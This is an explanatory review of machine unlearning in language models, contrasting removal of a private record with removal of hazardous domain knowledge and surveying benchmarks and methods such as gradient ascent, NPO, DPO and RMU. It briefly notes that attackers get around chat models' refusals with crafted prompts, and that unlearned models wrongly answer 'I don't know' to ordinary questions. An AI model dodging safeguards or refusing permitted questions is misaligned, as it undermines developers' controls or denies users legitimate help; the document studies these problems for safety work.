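# Unlearning Sensitive Information in Large Language Models: How It Differs from Removing Domain Knowledge, and What Conversational Use Changes

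## What language models retain and what unlearning asks of them

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or the system around it, so that chosen information no longer influences or appears in its output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers and policymakers have looked to it since around 2016 as a way to honour the European right to have personal data erased. The early work mostly concerned classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a few fixed categories. Large language models, which write open-ended text, brought new targets, such as copyrighted books or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) sorts the motives into access revocation, where someone wants their data back, and model correction, where the developer regrets something the model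 learned.

Teresa Bohm, an invented piano teacher, illustrates the first motive. Her phone number, 555-0142, once appeared on a village choir's web page. Virology illustrates the second, since most knowledge in the field is useful and some is dangerous. A language model may retain both the phone number and knowledge of virology after training, but it acquires them in different ways.

### How a number and a field get into a model

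A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its probability for a text of n tokens is the product of these single steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise this probability over an enormous body of text. The objective does not distinguish factual sentences from others, so *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) treats a model's knowledge as its capacity to produce factual output. For a factual question, this is expressed as p(answer | question), the probability the model gives the answer after the question. In this sense, a model "knows" Bohm's number if it gives those digits a high probability after the right words.

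No rule of arithmetic or grammar produces Bohm's number, 555-0142, so a model can predict the digits only by storing them. This need for storage separates memorisation from generalisation. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use compression to define the distinction precisely. A model has memorised a text to the extent that it allows a shorter encoding of the text than a good general model of the language would. The researchers trained transformers (the standard design for language models) on random bit strings, where there is nothing to generalise, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Seven random digits carry about 23 bits, so Bohm's number would fill the capacity of only six or seven parameters.

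A language model cannot store most of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that text. This is an extrapolation, because they measured the 3.6-bit figure on far smaller models, but the gap is so wide that the exact figure hardly matters. In their experiments on real text, models memorised until their capacity was full and then shifted towards learning general, reusable patterns.

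Language models do retain some phone numbers. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 genuine pieces of personal information from the public training corpus of Pythia, a family of open models. They prompted each model with up to 80 tokens that immediately preceded the item in the original document, then had it generate the most probable token at each step. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, exactly reproduced 13.6% of the items, including nearly 20% of the email addresses but only 3 to 5% of the phone numbers. Pythia models are old and small by current standards. Exact recall of email addresses rose with model size, but the trend for phone numbers was unclear.

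Whether the model memorised Bohm's number probably depends on how often the number appeared in the training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes repetition as the best-supported cause of extractable memorisation, and adds that larger models need fewer repeats. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks, draws on similar evidence to argue that the danger of word-for-word recall of pretraining text is overrated, especially for text that a model saw fewer than four times. On that view, Bohm's number is probably safe if it appeared only once, on one choir page, but the risk is real if a dozen directory sites copied that page. Bohm has no way of finding out whether they did.

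A model learns virology differently, from many textbooks, papers and forum posts that repeat the same facts in different words. The experiment in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) imitated this by spreading facts about each invented entity over 200 to 300 short documents per language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. It varied the documents because earlier work had shown that a model needs to see a fact in several wordings before it can use the fact in a new one. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports a related finding from a study that inserted fictional facts into pretraining at intervals. Each exposure slightly strengthened the model's knowledge of a fact, but that knowledge tended to fade. A field like virology consists of thousands of such facts, which the model learns gradually and together with the general biology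 that supports them.

A model stores both the number and the field in the same parameters. An operator could delete Bohm's number from a database by deleting its row, but Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly find and remove one training example from a model's parameters. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, describe the same problem in research on locating memories. They point out that there is no independent record of where a model stores anything, and that the neurons existing methods identify for one memorised passage are largely used for other memorised passages too. They created such a record by training models on the details of synthetic people and allowing the data about each group of people to change only its own assigned 5% of the eligible parameters, a restriction that ordinary training does not impose.

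### From base model to chat model

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If a user asks it for Teresa Bohm's phone number, it may well add a second question, because questions on the web often come in lists. Developers turn the base model into a chat model by training it further. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples of a task, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer.

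Even a little of this later training can change what a model outputs. Boglioni and colleagues found that their pretrained models struggled to answer questions about the people whose details they had learned. The researchers then taught the models to reply in question-and-answer form by instruction tuning only the last two layers on about 300,000 tokens. The tuning examples covered just 150 people, set aside for this purpose, but the tuned models could also give details of other people. Those details must already have been in the parameters, so a base model's failure to answer a question about Bohm is poor evidence that her number is absent.

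### The forget set and the model that never saw it

An unlearning method needs examples. The forget set shows what the model should no longer know. For Bohm it might hold the choir page and a few questions with her number as the answer, and for virology, papers on the dangerous part of the field. The retain set holds examples that help keep the rest of the model's knowledge and behaviour intact. It could in principle be all the remaining training data, but *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that in practice it is a small sample.

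The ideal result is the retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the standard notation. Write D for the training data, D_f for the part to forget, and A for the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. An unlearning procedure U starts from that model and should arrive where retraining would have led:

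U(A(D), D_f) ≈ A(D without D_f)

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on the same text give different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires that unlearning and retraining without the removed data produce the same probability distribution over possible models. Matching answers on a list of prompts would not establish this. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two results be close in some stated sense.

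A model can meet this goal without appearing ignorant. A model that never saw Bohm's number might say it doesn't know the number, or it might invent one, and either response would count as success. Liu points out that often nobody knows how the retrained reference would behave, and asks what a model should take Joe Biden to be, if not a politician. The difficulty is greater with virology, because a model trained without the forget set could still work out part of that set's contents from the remaining biology.

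Retraining the model to satisfy one request would mean repeating a run over trillions of tokens and then the chat training, and thousands of people might make such requests. Liu suggests that developers could collect requests and satisfy them together at the next scheduled retraining. One run would then cover many requests, but Bohm might wait a year, and someone would still have to find every trace of the target in the corpus. Most methods instead adjust the finished model, typically with further training that makes the forget set less probable while keeping the probability of the retain set steady.

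This leaves researchers without their standard of comparison in most real cases. Qiu and colleagues therefore restate the aim more loosely, saying that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should preserve everything else. Even this aim depends on a well-chosen forget set. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes two ways a personal request can go wrong. Bohm may leave out a detail the model has memorised, which then stays in the model. Or she may list details the model never learned, and training against those damages the model without improving privacy.

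### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that are often both called "unlearning", removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the target's influence on the model itself, for example by retraining without the choir page and its copies. Suppression keeps the target out of the model's outputs, though it may remain in the model. For example, a filter can blank out 555-0142 whenever the model writes it, without changing the parameters.

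Removal and suppression can each succeed without the other. A filter can block Bohm's number, but the number remains in the model for anyone who gets around the filter. Conversely, a model that was never trained on her number could still produce it by generalising from the many similar numbers in its training data. Bogen and colleagues also argue that removal applies to discrete pieces of training data and cannot reach a pattern that the model has assembled from many sources, such as a general grasp of how to synthesise a toxic molecule. If so, removal in the strict sense is possible for Bohm's number but not for hazardous virology, and most of what researchers call unlearning in language models, including methods that alter the parameters, is suppression.

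Xu and colleagues use the term "parametric unlearning" more broadly, for any method meant to remove the target by changing parameters, but they add that the change alone does not prove removal. Their usage is more practical for comparing methods because it allows removal to be tested afterward and does not rule it out by definition.

### Three tests and two comparisons

Three benchmarks recur throughout the research. In *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a model learns 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. One score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how far the unlearned model and a retrained reference favour true answers over false ones. A high value means that the test does not distinguish the two models. A second score, from 0 to 1, tracks what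 the model should still know. There is no fixed chance level, because the reference sets the standard. Retraining the reference is practical here because only the brief training on the invented authors needs repeating. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write questions closely related to hazardous knowledge without revealing it. Unlearning should lower the share of correct answers towards the 25% expected from guessing. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before unlearning.

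*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The score is again accuracy, and random guessing would score about 25%. Unlearning should leave this score unchanged. Researchers still use WMDP and MMLU together to check whether a model has lost the hazardous knowledge and kept the rest, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

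One comparison that runs through all of this work is between a private record, which is a specific fact about one person, and domain knowledge, which is a connected body of facts and skills. Hu and colleagues argue that findings about one may not hold for the other. They even classify TOFU as domain knowledge, because its answers are free prose about an author's life and work, whereas a phone number has one correct form.

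The other comparison is between text completion and conversation. Subramani and colleagues tested completion by supplying the words before a phone number and checking what the model wrote next. Maini and colleagues chose questions and answers for TOFU because that is how most people now use language models. The two tests can give different results, since a model might fail to continue the choir page with Bohm's number and still give it to a user who asks. Conversation also raises cases that rarely come up in completion. For example, Bohm herself might type her number into a chat and ask for a notice advertising piano lessons. The model should then reproduce the number correctly, regardless of what it has unlearned.

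## How a private record differs from a field of knowledge

A private record such as Teresa Bohm's seven-digit phone number is much smaller than a field such as hazardous virology, which spans thousands of papers. The two also differ in six other properties that affect how a developer chooses examples for unlearning, what a method might damage and how anyone can check the result. A request to forget everything about one person falls between these two cases.

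| | A private record | Everything about one person | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid wordings | One correct value | One value for some facts, many wordings for others | Countless wordings |
| Links to other knowledge | Few | Relatives, colleagues, places, works | Links throughout the field and into neighbouring ones |
| Boundary | Sharp for the value, vague for the documents that contain it | Vague, because nobody can list all the facts | Open to dispute even among experts |
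| Who asks | The person concerned | The person concerned, or a rights holder | The developer or a government |
| What must survive | Other people's records and all general knowledge | Connected people, and often some facts about the same person | The useful, harmless part of the same field |
| Tolerable leakage | Almost none | Depends on the fact | Some, if the remainder gives little help towards harm |

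### One correct value and few links

Hu and colleagues argue for studying private records separately because they differ from fields of knowledge in their wording and links. A private record usually has a fixed format and one correct value. Bohm's number is 555-0142, and 555-0143 belongs to someone else, so a tester can compare the model's answer with the true one character by character. Facts about virology have no standard wording. A model can explain in dozens of correct ways that soap destroys the outer membrane of some viruses, so testers use rough measures of text similarity such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that two texts share.

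The forget set differs too. For Bohm's number, it needs varied questions but only one answer. Hu and colleagues built their dataset this way, with four paraphrased questions and a single answer for each private detail of 400 invented people. For virology, the set needs varied answers as well as varied questions, and it can never be complete.

Private records also have few links to one another. Nobody can work out one person's social insurance number, which identifies people to the Canadian government, from another person's number or from the owner's birthday. A developer should therefore be able to remove one record without affecting the rest. Factual knowledge is more connected. For example, Hu and colleagues point out that cyberattacks draw on the same concepts as ordinary computer security. They conclude that nobody should assume a finding about knowledge also holds for private records.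 They report that storing an unlearned model's parameters at lower precision can bring back some forgotten knowledge, but on its own it brought back few private records.

The argument works best for identifiers that somebody assigned more or less at random. Hu and colleagues also gave their invented people postcodes and blood types, which do have links in real life. A household shares a postcode, and parents' blood types limit those of their children. Part of a record can also follow from a pattern. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) notes that many addresses in a well-known collection of Enron emails end in the same company domain. Similarly, if every phone number in Bohm's village starts with 555, anyone who knows this has only four digits left to find, leaving 10,000 possibilities instead of 10 million.

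However, these links only shorten the list of candidates for one value, whereas the links within virology help a model explain the subject. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, likewise describe personal details as isolated in meaning, although they found that a model can still forget some of them together.

### What a partial leak is worth

A model that has never seen a random nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it, so a single correct answer is close to proof that the model stored the number. WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, has four options per question, so a single correct answer is very weak evidence, and testers need to ask many questions and compare the score with 25%. Other personal details fall in between. The invented people in the dataset of Hu and colleagues have one of eight blood types and one of 31 birth years, so a model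 that knew nothing about them would still get about one blood type in eight right.

Near misses matter as well. If an attacker knows k of the nine digits and their positions, the number of remaining candidates is

10^(9 − k)

Someone who knows eight digits of a nine-digit number has only ten candidates left, few enough to try by hand. If the model prints all nine digits with one wrong, and the reader doesn't know which, there are still only 9 × 9 = 81 corrections to try.

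An average over many people can hide such a leak. Suppose a developer unlearns the nine-digit numbers of 100 people and then measures what share of the digits the model still gets right. A model that has forgotten everything will match about 10% of them by chance. Now suppose that it guesses for 99 people but gets eight of the nine digits right for the last one. The average becomes

(99 × 10% + 1 × 88.9%) / 100 ≈ 10.8%

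The score has hardly changed, and a count of fully correct numbers would almost certainly be zero in both cases. But an attacker could find the last person's number in at most 81 guesses, or in ten if they knew which digit was wrong.

Hu and colleagues score a nine-digit number by counting the fewest single-digit insertions, deletions or substitutions that would turn it into the true one (the edit distance) and dividing by nine. A number with one wrong digit has an error of only 0.11, so the measure captures the near miss for that person, but averaging over the whole forget set can hide it. For private records, it would make more sense to report the worst case, or to count the people whose numbers have been narrowed to a few candidates.

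Average accuracy is a more defensible measure of unlearning for a field of knowledge than for a private record, because doing harm with a field usually takes many facts together. If a model has learned the answers to a share k of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the 65.5% that Zephyr-7B scored on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning corresponds to having learned about 54% of the answers. A score of 30% after unlearning would correspond to about 7%.

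Whether 7% is acceptable depends partly on who is asking. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who knows almost everything needed to make a toxic molecule. The model might supply the missing piece, a detail about a single chemical reaction that is harmless on its own. A low average would not reveal this risk, although few users would know enough to make use of the detail.

### Rebuilding a capability from harmless knowledge

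The links within a field create a problem for unlearning that a random number does not. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, which typically consists of fairly localised facts and patterns, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields.

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn how to synthesise a certain chemical or exploit a certain security flaw. The model has to keep the rest of its knowledge of chemistry and programming, because most users need it. But a model that can combine ideas may use this harmless knowledge to work out what it has lost. Barez and colleagues add that removing one synthesis route might even lead the model to another that starts from different materials.

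Barez and colleagues order unlearning targets by how hard they are to trace back to training data. Individual training examples are the easiest. General knowledge spread over many documents is harder, and knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still. Capabilities are the hardest because they do not derive from any particular set of examples. Private data is at the easy end, so they call privacy "unlearning's most viable application".

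Useful knowledge is also harder to preserve when a developer removes a field of knowledge than when they remove a private record. With a person's private record, the developer wants to keep everything except a few values that hardly anyone else needs. In computer security, a model that has lost its detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new code, so trying to make the model safer in one respect could make it less safe in another.

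The argument that a model can reconstruct removed knowledge comes from a review, which does not measure how much a model can rebuild. That amount depends on what the developer removed and how well the model reasons, so the argument gets stronger as models improve. A model cannot deduce the exact molecular structure of the smallpox virus from a biology textbook, just as it cannot deduce Bohm's phone number. Bogen and colleagues give the virus's structure as an example of data that a developer might be able to remove. Many laboratory results are probably similar, since the only way to learn them is to do the experiment or read about it.

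The favourable verdict on privacy is relative. Barez and colleagues leave the subject largely to earlier surveys, and they point out that the law treats data as either deleted or not, while existing checks can give only probabilities. Their verdict also depends on the developer being able to identify the data, which is often difficult for text from the web. Chen and colleagues consider it practically impossible to find every private item in a web-scale corpus, where private and ordinary text are mixed. They therefore evaluate methods assuming that the developer has found only some of the records that need to be removed.

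Bohm's request specifies the phone number exactly, but not which documents it covers. A search for 555-0142 would find the choir page and its exact copies, but it would miss a page that spells the number out in words. Someone would also still have to decide what to do with a page that lists twenty other singers. Bogen and colleagues raise the same difficulty with photographs, asking whether a deletion request should cover family pictures, or pictures where the person is only in the background.

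For a hazardous field, even the target is unsettled. Bogen and colleagues describe topics such as synthetic biology as too broad and underspecified for a developer to know which documents to remove. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise the target several times as they discover new ways a harmful capability can appear. A developer who has chosen to restrict a field can at least make those revisions, with experts to write the forget set and no outside party waiting for an answer. Bohm knows her own number but has no access to the corpus or the model, so she has to rely on the developer to find the rest.

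### Observed and latent information

Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed from latent information, which explains why both arguments are only partly right. Observed information is data that the model explicitly received during training, whether a whole document, all the documents that mention Bohm, or only the seven digits inside one of them. Latent information is data that the model never explicitly received, but that someone can derive or elicit from it because of the patterns it learned.

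In a simple case, latent information is a deduction. If one sentence in the training data places Carlos at Susan's house for a party on Thursday and another gives her home city as Philadelphia, the model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even if the data never state this directly. The conclusion counts as latent information even if it is false, for example because Carlos joins the party by video. Bogen and colleagues call more elaborate combinations, such as artistic style and mathematical reasoning, higher-order concepts. They admit that the line between these and simpler latent information is somewhat arbitrary.

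In the strict sense, a developer can remove only observed information. Latent information may come from thousands of individually harmless documents, so in practice the developer can only suppress it.

Bohm's number is observed information, but information about her health may be latent. If a model has learned from many other people's data how age, occupation and medication go together with certain illnesses, a user who types in these details about Bohm may get a plausible diagnosis. Retraining the model without any of the pages that mention her would not prevent this, because the pattern comes from other people's data. Even a wrong diagnosis may violate her privacy, as Bogen and colleagues point out, and California privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when someone uses them to build a profile.

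Hazardous domain knowledge can mostly be derived from more general knowledge. For example, high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and removing all of it to prevent this would remove far more than anyone intends. The structure of the smallpox virus is an exception, because it is a discrete item that a model could only know from having read it.

Removal suits arbitrary details that a model can only have read, such as a phone number or the structure of a virus, but not information it can infer from other material, such as a person's illness or the recipe for a poison. This distinction only roughly matches the one between private and domain information. Identifiers such as phone numbers are arbitrary and most hazardous expertise is not, so the generalisations of Hu and colleagues and of Barez and colleagues are useful, but both kinds of information include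 exceptions.

### Forgetting everything about one person

Bohm might ask the developer to remove everything about her from the model. Researchers call this entity-level unlearning, and the entity can also be a book or a fictional character. Qiu and colleagues contrast it with the more common sample-level request, which specifies the texts to unlearn. Developers usually turn an entity-level request into a sample-level one by collecting or generating texts about the entity, but nobody can list all the information a model holds about a person.

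Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much an incomplete list weakens unlearning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from 2023, on the TOFU benchmark's fictional authors. For each author, 20 question-and-answer pairs contain everything the model could have learned. They then tried to remove an author using either those 20 pairs or 20 pairs that the model had generated. They tested five methods, including negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the target answers and has a weaker effect as they become unlikely. With NPO, the full list gave a forget quality of 0.53 and the generated list only 0.09. The model still gave the true answers an average probability of 0.51 after unlearning with the generated list, against 0.03 with the full list.

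Generating more pairs improved forgetting, but with most of the methods it also damaged the model's general ability. When Ma and colleagues kept the set at 20 pairs and replaced some of the generated ones with true ones, forgetting generally improved without this damage. The important factor was how much of the model's knowledge the set covered. They also found that entities learned in this brief extra training were easier to remove than those learned in pretraining, so tests on TOFU probably make the task look easier than it is.

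The facts about one person also support one another. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) uses the actor Jackie Chan as an example. A model holds many related facts about him, such as his birthplace and films, in different forms. If a developer edits these facts one at a time, the changes can conflict, and some phrasings of a question will still produce the old answer. Widening the forget set to cover those phrasings often damages what the model knows about closely related people.

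Removing an entity involves an amount of data closer to a field's than to a single record's. *Opt-Out* (2024) presents a dataset for removing 20 entities with popular Wikipedia pages. It contains 15,651 forget samples, or nearly 800 per entity, and 90,954 retain samples. It also includes 144 neighbouring entities that the model should retain information about.

Bohm could hardly supply such a dataset, and asking her for one would carry risks even if she could. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a forget set from a user creates another copy of the sensitive information, and that a malicious user could include data about someone else. They propose that the user give only a name or a short description. The developer then asks the model about the person many times, keeps the names and events that recur in its answers, asks further questions about them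 and generates a forget set from the results. In a test on real famous people, applying NPO with this forget set cut the model's score on questions about the target from 0.68 to 0.33, but also cut its score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.69 to 0.40.

This procedure suits celebrities, because a model can produce a lot of information about them. What the model had learned about TOFU's invented authors was often sparse and poorly connected, which makes it harder to draw out. Much the same is probably true of Bohm. Where a person falls between the two unlearning targets seems to depend largely on fame, with a film star closer to a field of knowledge and a village piano teacher closer to a few separate records.

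### Which facts about a person should stay

Making a model forget everything about a person is often too much. A novelist who wants her home address removed would presumably still like a model to know her books. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, built a benchmark called KnowUnDo to test whether unlearning methods can remove some facts about a person and keep others. For its privacy part, they had GPT-4 invent authors, then sorted the facts about each one with European and Californian privacy law in mind. A model should forget an author's address, email address and parents, but keep the author's name, genre, birth details and awards, which help the public understand the author's contribution. The privacy part contains 510 questions to forget and 549 to retain.

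Some researchers would sort these facts differently. Hu and colleagues treat year of birth as private, and Chen and colleagues do the same with the dates and places of birth of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset. Whether a fact is private depends on the person as well as the type of fact. Readers have a fair interest in when a novelist was born, for example, but few people need to know Bohm's birthday.

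Tian and colleagues taught these facts to Llama-2-7B-Chat and then applied then-current unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on the forget set. After gradient ascent, the model failed to give the private answer in 96.56% of cases, but its accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep fell from 100% to 2.50%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 45.29% to 33.05%. Tian and colleagues call this excessive unlearning.

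It helped to train the model on the facts worth keeping while it unlearned the private ones. With this combination, the model forgot 90.38% of the private answers and kept 66.02% of the others. Replacing the facts worth keeping with unrelated data reduced retention to 2.44%, so for this method the retain set had to contain facts close to the ones being forgotten.

Tian and colleagues also introduced MemFlex, a method that changes only the parts of the model where the updates for the private facts are large and differ in direction from those for the public facts. MemFlex had the best balance in the comparison, with 82.95% forgetting and 81.80% retention. The model still retained about one in six of the private answers and lost nearly one in five of the facts it should have kept.

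The balance was also easily upset by a change in the prompt. When the researchers put a stock instruction beginning "You are a helpful assistant" before each question, retention fell to 68.69% with MemFlex and to 29.36% with the combined training. They also tried a separate classifier that sorted questions into private and public without changing the language model. It caught 83.63% of the private questions without the instruction, but only 51.25% with it.

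## How unlearning methods change a model, and which target each suits

Most unlearning methods share an objective, of which Xu and colleagues give a general version. Its core is a forget term plus a weighted retain term:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and λ sets how much the retain term counts. The forget term falls as the model becomes less able to reproduce the forget set. The retain term rises as the model's behaviour on the retain set gets worse or moves away from the original. Training changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the sum. The retain term is usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set or the KL divergence, which measures how far the updated model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's.

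The retain term can sometimes improve forgetting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trained a chat model to forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors and varied the retain term's weight, λ. Raising λ from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and the model's general ability, but raising it to 5 made forgetting worse. They suggest that the retain set preserves the usual form of an answer while the forget term removes the facts. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers, much as a retrained model would.

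### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, which is the same as lowering

L_GA = average of log p(y | x)

over pairs of a prompt x and an answer y. It needs only the forget set. At each step the training computes the probability of the answer and changes the parameters in the direction that lowers it fastest.

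Gradient ascent doesn't stop on its own, because log p has no lower limit. Suppose the model at first gives Teresa Bohm's number, 555-0142, a probability of 0.9 after the words "Teresa Bohm's phone number is", and training lowers this to 0.009. The model now produces the number less than once in a hundred attempts, but gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability, and with a larger gradient than before. If we treat the number, for simplicity, as one option among many that the model scores, the gradient on its score has size 1 − p, which has risen from 0.1 to about 0.99.

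These further steps change parameters that the model uses for everything else. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they made the model forget two TOFU authors, forgetting was best at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. Such models tend to output repeated words and gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern that predicts when to stop.

In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) ran gradient ascent on MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles and Harry Potter books. The model then scored zero on questions about both the articles it was supposed to forget and the ones it was supposed to keep.

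Gradient ascent is also a poor choice for removing a field of knowledge. Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, tried to remove hazardous knowledge with LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with other terms. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 45.2%. Gradient ascent might work for a few short strings, if someone tests the model after every few steps.

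### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow this collapse. It compares the current probability p of each answer with the probability q that the original model gave it:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/q)^β)

As p approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) likewise attributes NPO's stability to this lower bound. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

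2p^β / (p^β + q^β)

With β = 1, the weight for Bohm's number is 1 at the start, when p and q are both 0.9. Once p has fallen to 0.009, the weight is 0.018/0.909, or about 0.02. The table shows the resulting push on the number's score.

| Probability of the number | Push from gradient ascent | NPO weight | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
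| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The weight depends heavily on β. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero, and the values used in practice are small. *UnPII* (Jeon, Kwon and Koo, 2026) sets β to 0.1, following the original implementation. At that setting, the weight is still 0.77 when the number's probability has fallen to 0.009. It is about 0.34 even at one in ten million, the probability of guessing seven random digits. For a short private record, NPO may therefore keep pushing the probability down well after the record has gone. A long answer's probability, however, is the product of many token probabilities, so it can shrink by dozens of orders of magnitude, which brings the weight close to zero.

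In a simplified mathematical setting, Zhang and colleagues show that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Their experiments are consistent with this result. When the forget set contained 20 TOFU authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that came close to the retrained reference while largely keeping the model's other abilities. After some tuning of the weights, it worked even when the forget set contained 90% of the authors.

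NPO degrades a model more slowly than gradient ascent, but it can still destroy the model's knowledge. In the MUSE tests of Di Gennaro and colleagues, NPO without a retain term ended at zero on both kept and forgotten material, as gradient ascent did. When the target was the Harry Potter books, adding a KL retain term preserved nearly all of the model's knowledge of the kept material, with a score of 67.7 compared with 69.1 before unlearning. On the news articles, the same combination lowered the score on kept material from 54.9 to 44.4, and the model still scored 51.8 on questions about the forgotten articles, compared with 32.6 for a retrained model.

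NPO suits targets that someone can write down as prompts and answers, such as Bohm's number. It suits a field like virology less well, because it acts on the answers in the forget set, which can never cover the whole field.

### Training towards a preferred answer

Gradient ascent and NPO make one answer less likely without specifying what should replace it. The simplest alternative is to train the model on the same questions with a new answer, such as "I don't know". The loss is the usual −log p(new answer | x). Because probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of the new answer leaves less for the old one.

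Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers. Developers normally use it to teach chat models which of two replies people prefer. Write p₊ and q₊ for the current and original probabilities of the preferred answer, and p₋ and q₋ for those of the rejected one:

L_DPO = −(1/β) × average of log σ(β log(p₊/q₊) − β log(p₋/q₋))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability grows by a larger factor than the rejected answer's, relative to the original model. Zhang and colleagues obtained NPO by dropping the preferred answer from this loss.

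Because DPO compares relative gains, its loss can become small while the model still gives the private answer. Suppose the probability of "I don't know" rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 and that of Bohm's number stays at 0.9. The preferred answer has become a thousand times more likely, so with β = 1 the value of σ is 0.999 and the gradient is close to zero, but the model still gives out her number nine times in ten. A developer who uses DPO should therefore check the probability of the number itself.

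The more visible failure in experiments is refusing too much. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained in either of these ways also tend to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), classifies training on "I don't know" as suppression, because it teaches the model to decline without establishing what information remains in its parameters. Training the model to give a plausible false answer would avoid the refusals, but a false phone number may belong to someone else.

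This kind of training suits a private record that users ask about directly. It adds little for a hazardous field, because developers already train chat models to refuse harmful questions. Li and colleagues turned to unlearning because attackers can get around such refusals with carefully written prompts.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection (RMU) does not target the probability of any answer. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. RMU changes the parameters so that these numbers become useless whenever the text concerns the target. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, write its forget term, apart from a constant factor, as

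L_forget = average of ‖z − c·u‖²

where z is the activation at one token of the forget set, u is a random direction chosen once at the start, and c sets the distance. The retain term is the average of ‖z − z₀‖² on the retain set, where z₀ is the activation in the original model. The developer picks a layer, runs both kinds of text through the model, and updates the parameters so that activations on the forget set move towards the single point c·u while those on the retain set stay where they were. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless input for every passage about the target.

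Li and colleagues needed a method that could remove knowledge of a whole field. A developer who wants to remove dangerous virology has only a sample of papers, so the method must generalise from these to new questions. Activations make this easier because passages on the same subject tend to have similar activations, even when they share few words. RMU uses a random direction, but CUT, an early form of the method, used the difference between the activations for a prompt that called the model a novice in a subject and one that called it an expert.

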